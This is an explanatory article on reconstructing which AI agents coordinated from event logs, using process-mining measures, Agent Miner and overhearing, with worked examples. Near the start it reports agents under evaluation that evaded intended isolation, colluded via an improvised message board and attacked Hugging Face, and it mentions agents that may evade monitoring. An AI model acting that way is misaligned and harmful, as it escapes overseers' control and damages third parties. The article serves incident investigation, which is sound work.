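# Reconstructing which AI agents coordinated, and with whom, from event logs

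## What has to be reconstructed, and what does an event log contain?

When a group of AI agents causes harm, investigators have to establish which agents worked together and how. Much of their evidence comes from event logs, the time-stamped records that software writes as it runs. Process mining, a research field that began in the late 1990s, uses such records to derive models of how work is done in hospitals, banks and factories. One branch of the field tries to recover how the people or programs doing the work interact.

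In July 2026, AI agents attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. OpenAI was evaluating the agents and had meant to isolate them from one another. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, found that roughly 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an improvised message board, and that about 700 of them later joined the attack.

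*Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) defines an AI agent as a system that pursues goals by making and carrying out plans in complex environments, with little human involvement. Most current agents combine a language model with code that gives the model its inputs and carries out its actions through tools such as a browser or a command line.

### What "they coordinated" can mean

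An investigator who concludes that agents A and B coordinated may mean that they communicated, that one delegated work to the other, or that they jointly produced something. Each claim needs its own evidence.

Communication means that information from agent A reached agent B. A record that A sent a message or wrote a file shows only that A made the information available. The investigator also needs a record that B received the message or opened the file or, failing that, something in B's later output that B could only have got from A. Logs of AI agents do not always contain this evidence. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 90 studies, counts a logging method as covering communication only if it captures exchanges between agents or system components, such as messages and handoffs. A method that records only an agent's own calls to its model and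 tools does not qualify, however detailed its records are.

Delegation means that A gave B a task and B took it on. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) adds a transfer of authority, responsibility and accountability to the definition. The narrower definition is more practical for reconstruction, because responsibility depends on rules and contracts as well as on what happened. The evidence consists of the assignment, its arrival at B, and B starting on that task when it otherwise would not have. *Auditable Agents* (2026) describes how easily the record of the assignment goes missing. Agent A delegates a task to agent B, B uses a third-party add-on, the add-on calls an outside service, and the service returns sensitive data. The audit log contains B's call but not the fact that A started the task, so an investigator working only from the log will stop at B.

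Two agents jointly produced an outcome if removing either agent would have changed it. A log cannot show this directly because it records only what happened. The investigator needs an experiment, such as rerunning the task without one of the agents, or a causal model in its place. Reruns are difficult with AI agents. *Foundations for Investigations of Agentic AI Systems* (2026), which draws on a forensic analysis of the open-source agent OpenClaw, notes that because language models do not decide deterministically, even a complete reconstruction of an agent's inputs cannot guarantee a single explanation of its behaviour.

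An agent's presence near a harm is poor evidence that it helped cause it. The survey *Beyond Individual Intelligence* (2026) distinguishes the causal relations that start and spread a failure from behaviour that merely co-occurs with it. It also describes work showing that one agent's action often affects the outcome only through other agents' responses, so the agent closest to the damage may not be the one that mattered most. Testing whether the harm would have happened without a given agent can also miss agents that contributed. *HANSARD* (2026), a proposed design for keeping evidence on multi-agent systems, uses the term "attribution laundering" for a harmful act spread over interchangeable agents, so that removing any one of them would have changed nothing. If any of fifty agents would have uploaded the same file, removing them one at a time would not show that any of them made a difference.

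The claims overlap only partly. Delegation implies communication, since B cannot take on a task that never reached it. But A and B can communicate without producing anything together, as when B reads a message from A and ignores it. Two agents that know nothing of each other can also overdraw a shared account by each making a payment, even if neither payment alone would overdraw it. This is joint production without contact, and I would hesitate to call it coordination in any ordinary sense.

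An investigator needs an unbroken chain of evidence to tie an exchange between agents to a later harm. *How Far Does the Poison Travel?* (2026) tested attacks on the protocols through which agents find and message one another, and tried to identify the agent at fault from the records. The protocols' own records contained what agents had advertised and exchanged, but nothing that causally linked this to the final consequence, and more records of the same kind did not supply that link. The study concludes that reliable attribution needs evidence of who authorised the task, which agent actually received the content and by what route, where an agent with authority first used it, and what verified consequence followed.

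### Agents, events and cases

Identifying who acted in a log takes particular care with AI agents. *AI Identity* (Otsuka, Toyoda and Leung, 2026) distinguishes the model (the trained weights), the configured agent (a model with its instructions and tools) and the running process, and notes that one configuration may run as thousands of simultaneous processes. An agent instance is one of these running copies. *A Novel Zero-Trust Identity Framework for Agentic AI* (2025) defines an instance to include its own state, memory and interaction history. Two instances of the same model do not share a memory just because they share weights, so an investigator needs evidence of contact between them, as with any other agents.

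Logs often don't distinguish between instances of an agent. Otsuka and colleagues report that only 21.9% of organisations treat agents as independent identities, while 45.6% run them on shared API keys, the credentials that programs present to a service. If ten agents share a key, the service's log shows them as one actor. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025) proposes giving each instance a unique identifier, which could also link sub-agents' activity to the agent that created them. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), the product of an international meeting of researchers and officials, also lists infrastructure for identifying agents and tracing their actions as a priority.

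An event is one recorded action. *Extracting and Pre-Processing Event Logs* (Fahland, 2022) requires only that it have a time and at least one other attribute. *Agent Miner* (Tour, Polyvyanyy and colleagues, 2022) defines an event *e* as a function from attribute names to values, with at least the attributes timestamp, case, activity and agent. If *e*(activity) = test and *e*(agent) = T, then agent T ran a test. The agent attribute may hold an instance or a type, so the single entry "tester" could cover six different testers. Most process-mining tools work without this attribute. Van der Aalst's *Process Mining* gives case, activity and timestamp as the usual requirements and treats the "resource", the field's word for whoever did the work, as optional, but an investigator of AI agents can hardly do without it.

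An event log is a collection of events recorded by a software system. Each event belongs to a case, which is a single piece of work, such as one order, one patient or one task for a team of agents. A case trace is the events of one case in chronological order.

Software rarely stores events in this form. Fahland stresses that the raw data is a table of events without cases, and that the analyst chooses which attribute defines a case. In Fahland's example, one event refers to an order, a user and a customer, and other events also refer to a delivery. Grouping the same table by order or by customer yields different sets of case traces. Events with no value for the chosen attribute belong to no case and drop out. With AI agents, the analyst might group events by user request, session or code repository. This choice affects which agents appear to have coordinated, because a method that looks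 for contact within cases will miss contact between two agents whose work falls in different cases.

The recorded order of events can also be unreliable. In a widely used log from a Dutch hospital, van der Aalst notes, 85% of events have the same timestamp as the event before, because the hospital kept only the date for many of them. In another public log, on sepsis patients, the figure is 30%. The order of rows in such a log depends partly on how the data were stored. Van der Aalst therefore defines an event log as a triple *L* = (*E*, #, ≺), where *E* is the set of events, # gives each event its attributes, and ≺ is a strict partial order. A partial order can place one event before another and leave a third unordered with respect to both. This suits logs with poor timestamps and logs that explicitly record what caused what. Many methods still need a single sequence, so the analyst has to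 choose an order for the unordered events.

Engineers of AI systems use some of the same words differently. By "trace" they usually mean an execution trace, the record of one run of an agent system with its messages, model calls and tool calls. A transcript is the record of a single agent's run, including its reasoning where the operator has kept it. These records can contain far more detail than a row in an event log. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) recommends that developers keep complete inputs and outputs for the model and the other components, with timestamps and identifiers, and make them available to investigators. Turning such material into events means deciding what counts as one action and discarding most of the content, so an analyst who finds a suspicious link in the event log should check it against the fuller record. *HANSARD* points out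 that even the fuller record has a weakness, because the suspects produce it.

### A process without a master plan

Process mining originally treated work as a single flow. For example, an order comes in, people check, approve and ship it, and the analyst recovers that sequence from the log. Tour (2023), in *Mining Agent-Based Models of Business Processes*, points out that this approach assumes a central, global flow of control linking all the events of a case. Many real processes have no such flow, and methods that assume one produce inaccurate models with too many connections to read.

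Agent system mining drops the assumption and treats the process as the result of autonomous agents, human or software, that each follow their own local behaviour and interact with one another. *Applying Organizational Mining to Discover Agent Systems from Event Data* describes this as working bottom-up from the agents, whereas conventional process mining works top-down from the changing state of the whole system. Cabac and colleagues used process mining to study multi-agent systems in 2006, and Flick and colleagues argued in 2010 that interacting agents were the best way to describe real processes in organisations. But when Tour and colleagues reviewed the literature in 2021, they found no publication that used explicit agents to describe the processes it discovered. Their 2022 algorithm, Agent Miner, was the first to do so from event data.

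Tour hypothesizes that models built from agents should be simpler and more accurate. This is attractive for investigators of AI incidents, who are already looking for agents and the links between them. But accuracy in this field means how well a model matches the log. Tour and colleagues score a model by how many of the log's case traces it can reproduce, and by how few sequences it allows that the log does not contain. A model could do well on both scores and still include a link between two agents that never had any contact. Detecting that error requires ground truth, an independent record of what happened.

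### A small log and its hidden truth

An example with a team of four agents shows the difference. Planner P divides up the work, researcher R looks things up, coder C writes software, and tester T checks it. Each letter stands for one agent instance. The team completes two cases, and its software records eleven events.

| Event | Time | Case | Agent | Activity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| e1 | 09:00 | 1 | P | plan |
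| e2 | 09:02 | 1 | P | assign |
| e3 | 09:05 | 1 | R | search |
| e4 | 09:06 | 1 | C | code |
| e5 | 09:20 | 1 | T | test |
| e6 | 09:25 | 1 | C | fix |
| e7 | 09:40 | 1 | P | report |
| e8 | 10:00 | 2 | P | plan |
| e9 | 10:03 | 2 | C | code |
| e10 | 10:15 | 2 | T | test |
| e11 | 10:20 | 2 | P | report |

In case 2, the order of events matches what happened. P gave the work to C, C passed the code to T, and T returned the result to P, so the true links are P→C, C→T and T→P.

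In case 1, by contrast, P gave tasks to R and C in parallel. R sent its findings back to P, and C never read them. C passed its code to T, T reported a fault to C, and C sent the repaired version to P. The true links are P→R, P→C, R→P, C→T, T→C and C→P. There was no link from R to C, but someone reading down the table would probably conclude that R handed its research to C, because C's first event comes directly after R's. No pair of neighbouring rows in case 1 corresponds to either of the real links P→C and R→P.

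The software would have written the same seven rows if P had given the whole job to R, and R had passed its findings to C with a request for code, so reading the rows more closely would not help. Mishra and Sharad (2026), in *Observability for Delegated Execution in Agentic AI Systems*, make the general point that audit logs and execution traces can be identical under several incompatible accounts of who delegated what. They propose attaching the delegation to each action when the agent performs it. In case 1, a pointer from C's code event back to P's assign event would show that C's task came from P. To find out whether C also read R's findings, the investigator would need a record of what C opened.

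R's role depends on whether the code or the report caused the harm. If the code did, R played no part, because R's findings went only to P, and P sent nothing further to C. If the report did, R may well have contributed, because P could have used R's findings to write it, though the log doesn't record whether P did.

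## How do counts of handovers turn a log into a map of who worked with whom?

Process mining can draw such a map from a simple assumption, the same one that would mislead a reader of case 1, that if C acts directly after R in the same case, R handed work to C. In 2005, *Discovering Social Networks from Event Logs*, by van der Aalst, Reijers and Song, introduced a family of measures based on this idea and a few related ones. Each measure produces a graph with people or programs as nodes and a number on each link. This form comes from sociometry, the study of relationships within groups, which Jacob Moreno developed in the 1930s and which had mostly relied on surveys. Standard network software can then find the best-connected nodes or the tightest clusters.

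### Handover of work

The basic measure counts how often an event by agent *i* comes directly before an event by agent *j* in the same case. It divides this by the number of direct successions in the whole log:

*H*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *N*(*i*, *j*, 1) / Σ (|*c*| − 1)

Both sums run over the cases *c*. *N*(*i*, *j*, 1) is the number of times in case *c* that *j* acts one place after *i*, and |*c*| is the number of events in the case. In the example log, the two cases have seven and four events, so there are 6 + 3 = 9 direct successions. C→T occurs twice, once in each case, and scores 2/9. P→R, R→C, T→C, C→P, P→C and T→P occur once each and score 1/9. The ninth succession is from P to itself, between planning and assigning, and gives no information about contact between agents.

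A second version counts each pair at most once per case and divides by the number of cases. C→T then scores 2/2, and the other six links each score 1/2. Passing one order back and forth fifty times would add no more to a link's score than passing it on once.

Direct succession misses the real link P→C in case 1, because R's search comes between P's assignment and C's coding. A further variant therefore also counts pairs that are further apart, at a discount:

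*H*β(*i*, *j*) = Σ Σ βᵈ⁻¹ *N*(*i*, *j*, *d*) / Σ Σ βᵈ⁻¹ (|*c*| − *d*)

The inner sums run over *d*, the distance between the two events, from 1 to |*c*| − 1. β is between 0 and 1. With β = 0.5, a direct succession counts as 1, a succession with one event in between as 0.5, and one with two events in between as 0.25.

The last refinement counts a succession only if the second activity causally depends on the first. The formulas stay the same, but *N* now includes only pairs of events that meet this condition. The analyst takes the causal dependencies from a process model or derives them from the log.

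### Checking the links against the hidden truth

The table applies three versions of the measure to case 1. It leaves out the division because every pair in a column has the same denominator. For the last column, I assume the analyst knows the dependencies: searching and coding depend on P's plan and assignment, testing depends on coding, fixing depends on testing, and the report depends on the search and on either a fix or a passed test.

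| Link | Real in case 1? | Direct successions | All distances, β = 0.5 | All distances, causal pairs only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| P→R | yes | 1 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| C→P | yes | 1 | 1.25 | 1.00 |
| C→T | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| T→C | yes | 1 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| P→C | yes | 0 | 0.94 | 0.75 |
| R→P | yes | 0 | 0.13 | 0.13 |
| R→C | no | 1 | 1.25 | 0 |
| R→T | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0 |
| T→P | no | 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
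| P→T | no | 0 | 0.38 | 0 |

Precision is the share of inferred links that are real, and recall is the share of real links that the method infers. Direct succession infers five links in case 1, and four are real, so its precision is 4/5 = 0.80. Case 1 had six real links, so recall is 4/6 ≈ 0.67.

Counting at all distances finds the two missing links and raises recall to 1.00, but it also adds three false links, which lowers precision to 6/10 = 0.60. Setting a threshold doesn't help much. The false link R→C scores higher than the real exchanges between C and T, and a threshold high enough to remove it would leave only P→R. The real link R→P has the lowest score because R finished early and P reported last.

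Restricting the count to causal pairs removes R→C and leaves seven links, six of them real, for a precision of 0.86 and a recall of 1.00. The one false link left is T→P. A report can depend on a passed test, as it did in case 2, but in case 1 the test failed and the report depended on the fix. The measure still counts T→P in case 1 because it applies the same general dependencies between activities to every case.

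That improvement also depends on someone knowing that the coding did not need the search. Van der Aalst and colleagues suggest deriving dependencies from the log itself with the α-algorithm, which treats two activities as parallel when they appear next to each other in both orders. The example log has search before code once and never the reverse, so the algorithm would infer a dependency and R→C would remain. A larger log makes this mistake less likely, but ten parallel activities can occur in 10! = 3,628,800 orders, and no realistic log contains them all.

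Merging the two cases into one map makes direct succession look more accurate than it is. The merged map and the true map each have seven links and share six, so precision and recall are both 0.86. The gain comes from case 2, where C does act directly after P, so it doesn't help an investigator who needs to know what happened in case 1.

The link R→C is false because one agent can act after another without the two communicating. The measure uses only the order of events and the agents' names, and neither shows whether anything passed between them.

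More data would not help. If P briefed R and C in parallel in a thousand cases, and R always finished first, R→C would become one of the strongest links on the map. A statistical test against random ordering would not remove it either, because R would always come before C. Analysts still read handover counts as a sign of a relationship. *An Experimental Comparison of Alternative Techniques for Event-Log Augmentation* (2025), for example, uses them to indicate how strongly two workers are connected in the process.

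### Subcontracting, shared cases and similar work

Subcontracting looks for work that goes out and comes back. In its direct form it counts the places where *i*, *j* and *i* again perform three consecutive events:

*S*(*i*, *j*) = Σ *M*(*i*, *j*) / Σ (|*c*| − 2)

*M*(*i*, *j*) is the number of such triples in case *c*. The example log has 5 + 2 = 7 possible triples, and only one fits the pattern (C codes, T tests, C fixes), so *S*(C, T) = 1/7. P's delegations to R and C, the only assignments in case 1 that we know of, score zero because several events pass before P acts again.

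A discounted variant also covers longer gaps. If *i*'s two events are *n* places apart, each event by *j* between them counts as βⁿ⁻², and the denominator becomes Σ Σ βⁿ⁻² (|*c*| − *n*)(*n* − 1). This variant detects P→R in case 1, but it gives P→T the same score, although P gave T nothing, because R and T each acted once between P's assignment and P's report. As with handovers, the analyst can restrict either form to causal pairs.

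Working together ignores order altogether:

*W*(*i*, *j*) = (cases in which both *i* and *j* acted) / (cases in which *i* acted)

The measure is asymmetric. R shares its only case with P, so *W*(R, P) = 1/1, while P shares one of its two cases with R, so *W*(P, R) = 1/2. R's score with T is also 1, though the two never exchanged anything. An investigator can use the measure to narrow down possible contacts, provided that the cases are defined broadly enough to include the contact.

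Similarity of activities compares what agents do. Each agent gets a profile, a list of how often it performed each activity. For agents *i* and *j*, let *x* and *y* be their counts for an activity. The options include:

- Minkowski distance, (Σ |*x* − *y*|ⁿ)^(1/*n*), where the sum runs over activities and *n* is a chosen whole number. It treats a busy worker and an idle one as different even if they do the same job.
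- Hamming distance, the number of activities that exactly one of the two performed, divided by the number of activities in the log.
- Pearson's correlation, Σ(*x* − *x̄*)(*y* − *ȳ*) / √(Σ(*x* − *x̄*)² Σ(*y* − *ȳ*)²), which is close to 1 when the two profiles rise and fall together.

Hamming distance can make two specialists look similar even if they have no activity in common, because it counts activities that neither performed as agreement. R only searches and T only tests, so they differ on two of the seven activities and agree on the other five. Their distance is 2/7, the smallest of any pair in the example.

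Similarity can help work out roles or flag two names in a log that may belong to one actor, but none of these scores is evidence of contact.

Some logs also record when one worker reassigns a task to another. A fifth measure counts these events for each pair and divides by Σ (|*c*| − 1). It comes closest to evidence of delegation, because the software recorded the transfer and the analyst does not have to infer it from the order of rows.

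### What the measures found in an invoice office

The same 2005 paper applied the measures to a log from a provincial office of the Dutch national public works department. The log covered 4,988 invoices and 33,603 events, performed by 43 employees. It had no reassignments, so the measure based on them could not be used.

How connected the same office looks depends on the measure used. The handover-of-work measure produced 406 links, over a fifth of all those possible. The subcontracting measure produced 146 and left eight people unconnected. By the working-together measure, an employee worked with about 24 others on average.

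The researchers showed the results to the managers of the three departments most involved, who recognised much of it. The best-connected people were mostly assistants in the administrative department, which both prepares and completes every invoice. Project leaders ranked near the bottom because they only certify that goods have arrived. Some senior staff also ranked low. This surprised the managers, and may mean that the senior staff left much of the work to their juniors.

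Some logins in the log also did not correspond neatly to people doing the ordinary work. System administrators and managers used auxiliary logins for exceptional situations, such as withdrawing an invoice that was already being processed. "So, auditors can derive this type of information too," one manager remarked. One employee, user16, appeared isolated in the similarity network, which puzzled the managers until one of them realised that user32 was the same person, a fact that could not have been established from the log alone.

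Subcontracting interested the managers most. They suspected that staff were sending invoices to the wrong colleague, who then sent them back. A follow-up analysis, which also counted returns to a close colleague of the sender, found at least one return of either kind in over 17% of invoices. In response, management reinforced an existing rule that staff in doubt should phone the intended recipient first.

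This is decent evidence that the measures can reveal how an office works, but much weaker evidence that individual links are right. The managers judged the broad pattern after the researchers had shown it to them, and nobody compared the 406 handover links with a separate record of who had dealt with whom, so their precision and recall are unknown.

A later hospital study used a different measure and came closer to an independent check. In *Measuring Collaboration Through Concurrent Electronic Health Record Usage*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2021) examined four months of audit logs from a neonatal intensive care unit, with 3,303 workers and 382 patients. They linked workers who were active in the same patient's record at overlapping times. They then asked experts from the field how likely various pairs were to interact through the record system, without telling them the results from the logs.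 On a scale from 1 to 5, the experts gave an average of 3.54 to pairs rated as likely from the logs and 2.64 to pairs rated as unlikely.

So the logs did contain information about collaboration. But the questions were about kinds of worker, such as a neonatal nurse and a neonatologist, not two named people on a particular day. The "unlikely" pairs also scored well above 1. I would not use a result like this to say that two particular people had worked together.

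### Where the counts go wrong

The error in case 1 comes from parallel work, and the original paper gives another example. Mike performs activity B and John then performs C, so the simple count records a handover from Mike to John, although B and C can happen in either order. The count can also record a handover when one event follows another by coincidence. For example, a hospital log might show a blood sample directly before a patient's death, although the sample did not cause the death.

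Batch processing changes the order of logged events but not who dealt with whom. *Discovering Business Process Simulation Models in the Presence of Multitasking* (2020) describes workers who keep several tasks open at once, for instance because they are waiting for missing information. The recorded start and end times are then a poor guide to when they worked on each task. Suppose R clears its queue in batches and records its search at 09:10 instead of 09:05. C's coding at 09:06 now comes first, and direct succession yields P→C, C→R, R→T, T→C and C→P. Only three of these handovers are real, so precision falls from 0.80 to 0.60 and recall from 0.67 to 0.50.

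Shared logins hide links. If C and T used the same key, K, case 1 would read P, P, R, K, K, K, P. The handovers between C and T would look like K following itself, and R→K would appear as a new link. Conversely, if one worker has two logins, the log can show handovers between two actors when there was only one.

Work assigned by software is subtler to interpret, because a transfer may be real even if neither worker chose it. When a workflow system sends each finished item to the next free worker, A's event precedes B's, but A did not choose B and may not know that B exists. *From Global Policies to Local Strategies* (2026) treats handovers as a policy, a conditional probability distribution that an optimiser can adjust to improve the process. If software enforced such a policy, one could largely reconstruct it from the handover counts. Similarly, when a controlling program calls AI agents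 in a fixed order, a strong link between two of them is evidence of how the program works, but little evidence that the agents decided to cooperate.

### Software agents and overheard messages

Researchers who applied process mining to software agents often had better data, because their agents sent one another explicit messages. In *Process Mining in a Multi-Agent Auctioning System*, van Dongen, van Luin and Verbeek (2006) mined the communication logs of a simulated auction. They argued that this could help people understand the agents' behaviour, and even help an agent discover why another had made a decision.

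If each message names its sender and receiver, the analyst does not have to infer that link from the order of events. What remains is to find out which messages belong together and what pattern they follow. Cabac, Knaak and colleagues (2006), in *Analysis of Multi-Agent Interactions with Process Mining Techniques*, did this in several steps:

1. Connect each reply to the message it answers, using tags in the messages, and merge threads that share a tag into one conversation.
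2. Group conversations in which similar types of message follow one another.
3. Replace the agents' names with roles, such as customer or mediator.
4. Derive a model of the order in which the roles exchange messages, including any parallel parts.

In the demonstration, the tool separated the negotiations between a customer, a mediator and a service provider from unrelated start-up messages, and reconstructed the protocol correctly. Grouping the messages required a carefully tuned threshold, and the method could not properly handle protocols in which the number of agents in a role varies, as when one agent invites bids from many others. We can't tell from one worked example how often the method would succeed elsewhere.

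Related work, called overhearing, monitored agents through the messages they sent each other. *Representing Conversations for Scalable Overhearing* (2011) treats the agents as black boxes and tracks only their roles and how far each conversation has progressed. Hiel's 2005 thesis on learning interaction protocols by overhearing used extended hidden Markov models, in which a series of unobserved states produces the messages. According to Cabac and colleagues, the thesis did not account for parallel activity or the agents' roles, and Hiel suggested using process mining to handle parallel protocols.

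*Monitoring Teams by Overhearing* (Kaminka, Pynadath and Tambe, 2011; first published in 2002) is the most thorough test of overhearing. Its system, Overseer, inferred what each agent in a team of 11 to 20 was doing during a simulated evacuation. A team of 11 sent about 100 messages in a run, whereas reporting every change of state would have taken about 2,000. Overseer's best guess was right 84% of the time on average, and between 72% and 97% of the time in individual runs. Treating each agent separately had given less than 4%. Much of the improvement came from assuming that teammates were carrying out the same joint plan and from knowing when they would normally send messages.

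These figures measure how well Overseer inferred the agents' activities, not whether it found the right links. Overseer also had information that an investigator may lack, namely the team's possible plans, its hierarchy, and the sender of each message. The researchers assumed that the agents were truthful and did not try to avoid monitoring, which may not be true of agents that have caused harm.

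Logs from today's AI agents may contain their messages, but *Know the Shape, Find the Fault* (2026) notes that agent frameworks log in different formats and may not explicitly record who communicates with whom. If a log records assignments, an analyst can use them instead of succession. *CoLFA* (2026), a method for finding the step at which a team of AI agents went wrong, links an agent's decision to the most recent earlier step in which another agent assigned that agent work. In case 1, this rule would skip R's search and link C's coding to P, provided that P's assign event names C.

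## How does the Agent Miner algorithm discover agents and their interactions?

Handover counts show which agents handed work to which others, and how often, but not what each agent did in its turn or whether two agents worked in parallel. Agent Miner, an algorithm by Tour and colleagues, is meant to recover this as well. It derives a model of each agent and a model of how the agents interact, then joins them into one model of the whole process. All of these models are Petri nets, which can represent parallel work.

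### Petri nets

A Petri net has places, drawn as circles, and transitions, drawn as boxes. Arrows run from places to transitions and transitions to places. A place can hold tokens, and the arrangement of tokens across the net, called a marking, represents the current state of the system.

A transition can fire when every place with an arrow into it holds a token. Firing takes one token from each of those places and puts one into each place that the transition points to. If *M* is the marking before transition *t* fires, the marking afterwards is

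*M*′ = (*M* ∖ •*t*) ⊎ *t*•

where •*t* is the set of places that lead into *t*, and *t*• is the set of places that *t* leads to. Most transitions carry a label, such as the name of an activity. Others are silent. They do internal work, such as splitting the flow in two, and correspond to no event in the log.

The true course of case 1 in the example log can be drawn as a small Petri net. P's assignment puts a token into each of two places. One token allows R to search and the other allows C to code. P's report needs a token from R's branch and another from C's, so it comes last. R's search can happen before, during or after the work of C and T, but no path leads from R to C.

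Agent Miner uses workflow nets, which have one place where a case starts and one where it ends, with everything else on a path between them. A workflow net is safe if no place can hold more than one token. It is sound if every transition can fire at some point, every case can reach the end, and no tokens remain elsewhere when the case ends. A sound net cannot get stuck, but it can still be an inaccurate model of what happened.

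### From a log to a set of nets

The algorithm has six steps:

1. Cut each case into stretches. Two events belong to the same stretch if the same agent performed both in the same case and no other agent acted in that case between them. Events in other cases do not interrupt a stretch.
2. Keep the first event of each stretch and label it with the agent's name. These events, in order within each case, form the interaction log.
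3. Run an ordinary process-discovery algorithm on the interaction log. The result is the interaction net, whose labelled transitions stand for agents.
4. Collect each agent's stretches in a log of its own.
5. Run a discovery algorithm on each of these logs. The result is one net per agent, whose labelled transitions stand for activities.
6. Replace each agent's transition in the interaction net with that agent's own net, and simplify. The combined net can replay whole cases.

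The analyst chooses the discovery algorithms for steps 3 and 5. Tour and colleagues used two established algorithms, Inductive Miner and Split Miner, for the interaction net. They modeled the agents with a directly-follows graph, which has an arrow from one activity to another wherever the second came immediately after the first, and then translated the graph into a Petri net.

This choice is based on the assumption that each agent does one thing at a time, so parallel work arises only between agents. Tour and colleagues also removed from the interaction nets any loops in which an agent directly follows itself, because the cuts in step 1 rule this out. The combined net is always safe and sound if step 3 uses Inductive Miner.

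### The example log again

In the example log, the first two steps give the following result.

| Case | Stretches | Interaction trace |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | P: plan, assign; R: search; C: code; T: test; C: fix; P: report | P, R, C, T, C, P |
| 2 | P: plan; C: code; T: test; P: report | P, C, T, P |

The agents' own nets are simple. P's log contains four stretches (plan and assign, report, plan, report), so its net allows P either to plan, with or without assigning afterwards, or to report. C's net allows it either to code or to fix. The nets for R and T each contain a single activity, search for R and test for T.

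The interaction net is harder to get right. R never acts directly after C in this log, so Inductive Miner places R before C as an optional step. This creates the same false link from R to C that the α-algorithm produces.

It remains because step 2 keeps the same information about contact as a handover count. The successive pairs in the first interaction trace are P→R, R→C, C→T, T→C and C→P. These are the five links that direct succession found in case 1, so precision is again 0.80 and recall 0.67. The later steps arrange these successions into a model but add no evidence about who dealt with whom.

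With a larger log, Agent Miner can do better than a simple count, but only if the order of R and C varies. If C sometimes started before R, the log would contain both R→C and C→R. A simple count would then produce two false links instead of one, whereas a discovery algorithm could put R and C on parallel branches with no path between them.

Parallel work also breaks up the stretches. Suppose R had run a second search at 09:08, after C's coding event and before T's test. The interaction trace for case 1 would become P, R, C, R, T, C, P, although R and C were each working on their own task. If we read each change of agent as a handover, this trace contains six links, of which only P→R, T→C and C→P are real. The real link C→T is missing, and precision and recall both fall to 0.50. An AI agent that makes many short tool calls while its teammates do the same would leave a similar but much longer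 trace.

The last step also loses some information. It inserts P's whole net wherever P appears, which allows P to either plan or report at both the start and the end of a case. The combined net would therefore accept a case in which P begins with a report and finishes with a plan. An investigator who wants to know what P did in its first turn would need to look at the stretches themselves.

### Grouping agents into types

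In their evaluation, Tour and colleagues first grouped the agent instances into types, so that the algorithm had fewer agents to model. They drew a directly-follows graph for each instance and compared the graphs. If *D*₁ and *D*₂ are the sets of arrows in the graphs of two instances, the distance between them is

1 − max(|*D*₁ ∩ *D*₂| / |*D*₁|, |*D*₁ ∩ *D*₂| / |*D*₂|)

The distance is 0 if one graph contains every arrow of the other, and 1 if they share no arrows. A clustering step groups instances that are close together into types, and the type's name then replaces the instance's name on every event.

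The formula suits an office where a junior does part of what a senior colleague does, but it is risky for an incident investigation. Suppose forty agents read files and write summaries, and one of them also uploads what it has written. An ordinary agent has one arrow, read→write. The uploader has two, read→write and write→upload. The distance between them is 1 − max(1/1, 1/2) = 0, so the clustering would probably group the uploader with the rest. The model would then show the agent that the investigator is looking for as just another summariser.

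Grouping instances by type also hides handovers. If one tester passes work to another and both are labeled "tester", step 1 treats their work as a single unbroken stretch. Agent Miner accepts instances as well as types, so an investigator who needs to know which running copies were in contact should keep the instances, even though the model will be larger.

The formula also fails for agents that never perform two events in a row, which in the example log are R, C and T. These agents have no arrows between activities, so the formula divides zero by zero unless the analyst adds markers for the start and end of each stretch. *AgentSimulator* (2024), a method for simulating business processes from their logs, avoids this by grouping workers by the activities they perform. It also keeps one agent for each worker and treats the type as a property of that agent, so individual workers remain identifiable.

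The analyst partly decides the number of types. For an earlier evaluation, Tour (2022) asked for seven agents in every dataset and set the maximum distance between graphs at 0.25 for business logs and 0.5 for synthetic ones. A map with seven agents may therefore reflect the settings more than the organisation.

The later study *Applying Organizational Mining to Discover Agent Systems from Event Data* starts from this weakness, noting that the quality of Agent Miner's results depends on the agent types. It turns to organisational mining, the branch of process mining that identifies groups of staff from logs. These methods can group people by which cases they handle and when they work, as well as by what they do. For example, two employees with identical tasks may belong in different groups if they serve different customers. Better groups should produce a better model, but they would not correct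 the false link from R to C, which arises even when every agent is its own type.

### Fit to the log

Precision and recall are defined differently for a process model than for a set of links. Let *L* be the set of distinct case traces in the log and *M* the set of traces that the model allows. In the simplest version, recall is |*L* ∩ *M*| / |*L*|, the share of the log's distinct traces that the model can replay, and precision is |*L* ∩ *M*| / |*M*|, the share of the model's traces that appear in the log. A model with a loop allows infinitely many traces, so Tour and colleagues used entropy-based measures instead. With these measures, a model always scores higher on precision if it allows fewer traces that are missing from the log.

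The first test used an invented clinic with five doctors and 1,024 patients. Doctor d1 checks each patient, analyses the result and, if there is a risk of illness, prescribes tests and preventive therapy. Doctors d2 and d4 carry out the tests, d3 and d5 provide the therapy, and d1 then checks the patient again. The clustering correctly sorted the doctors into three types, with d1 in one, d2 and d4 in another, and d3 and d5 in the third.

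Tour and colleagues built models from 32 of the patients and set both algorithms to produce nets that could replay all 32 case traces, so both nets had a recall of 1.0. Agent Miner's combined net had 155 nodes and arcs and a precision of 0.37, while the net from Inductive Miner alone had 175 nodes and arcs and a precision of 0.16. When they measured the combined net against all 1,024 patients, recall was still 1.0 and precision rose to 0.43.

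The results on real data were much less favourable. Tour and colleagues tested the algorithms on nine public logs from the Business Process Intelligence Challenge, an annual competition that supplies business data. They ran each algorithm at ten settings, from heavy filtering to none. The table shows the most precise net that each algorithm found when the labels contained only activities. Size is the number of nodes and arcs.

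| Log | Inductive Miner: size | Recall | Precision | Agent Miner: size | Recall | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2011 | 592 | 0.72 | 0.41 | 466 | 0.92 | 0.35 |
| 2012 | 454 | 0.88 | 0.32 | 333 | 0.80 | 0.18 |
| 2013 | 105 | 0.78 | 0.62 | 69 | 0.62 | 0.64 |
| 2014 | 335 | 0.55 | 0.45 | 231 | 0.78 | 0.36 |
| 2015 | 199 | 0.95 | 0.35 | 122 | 0.95 | 0.34 |
| 2017 | 241 | 0.91 | 0.26 | 597 | 0.94 | 0.15 |
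| 2018 | 350 | 0.88 | 0.13 | 535 | 0.86 | 0.09 |
| 2019 | 375 | 0.54 | 0.46 | 191 | 0.65 | 0.34 |
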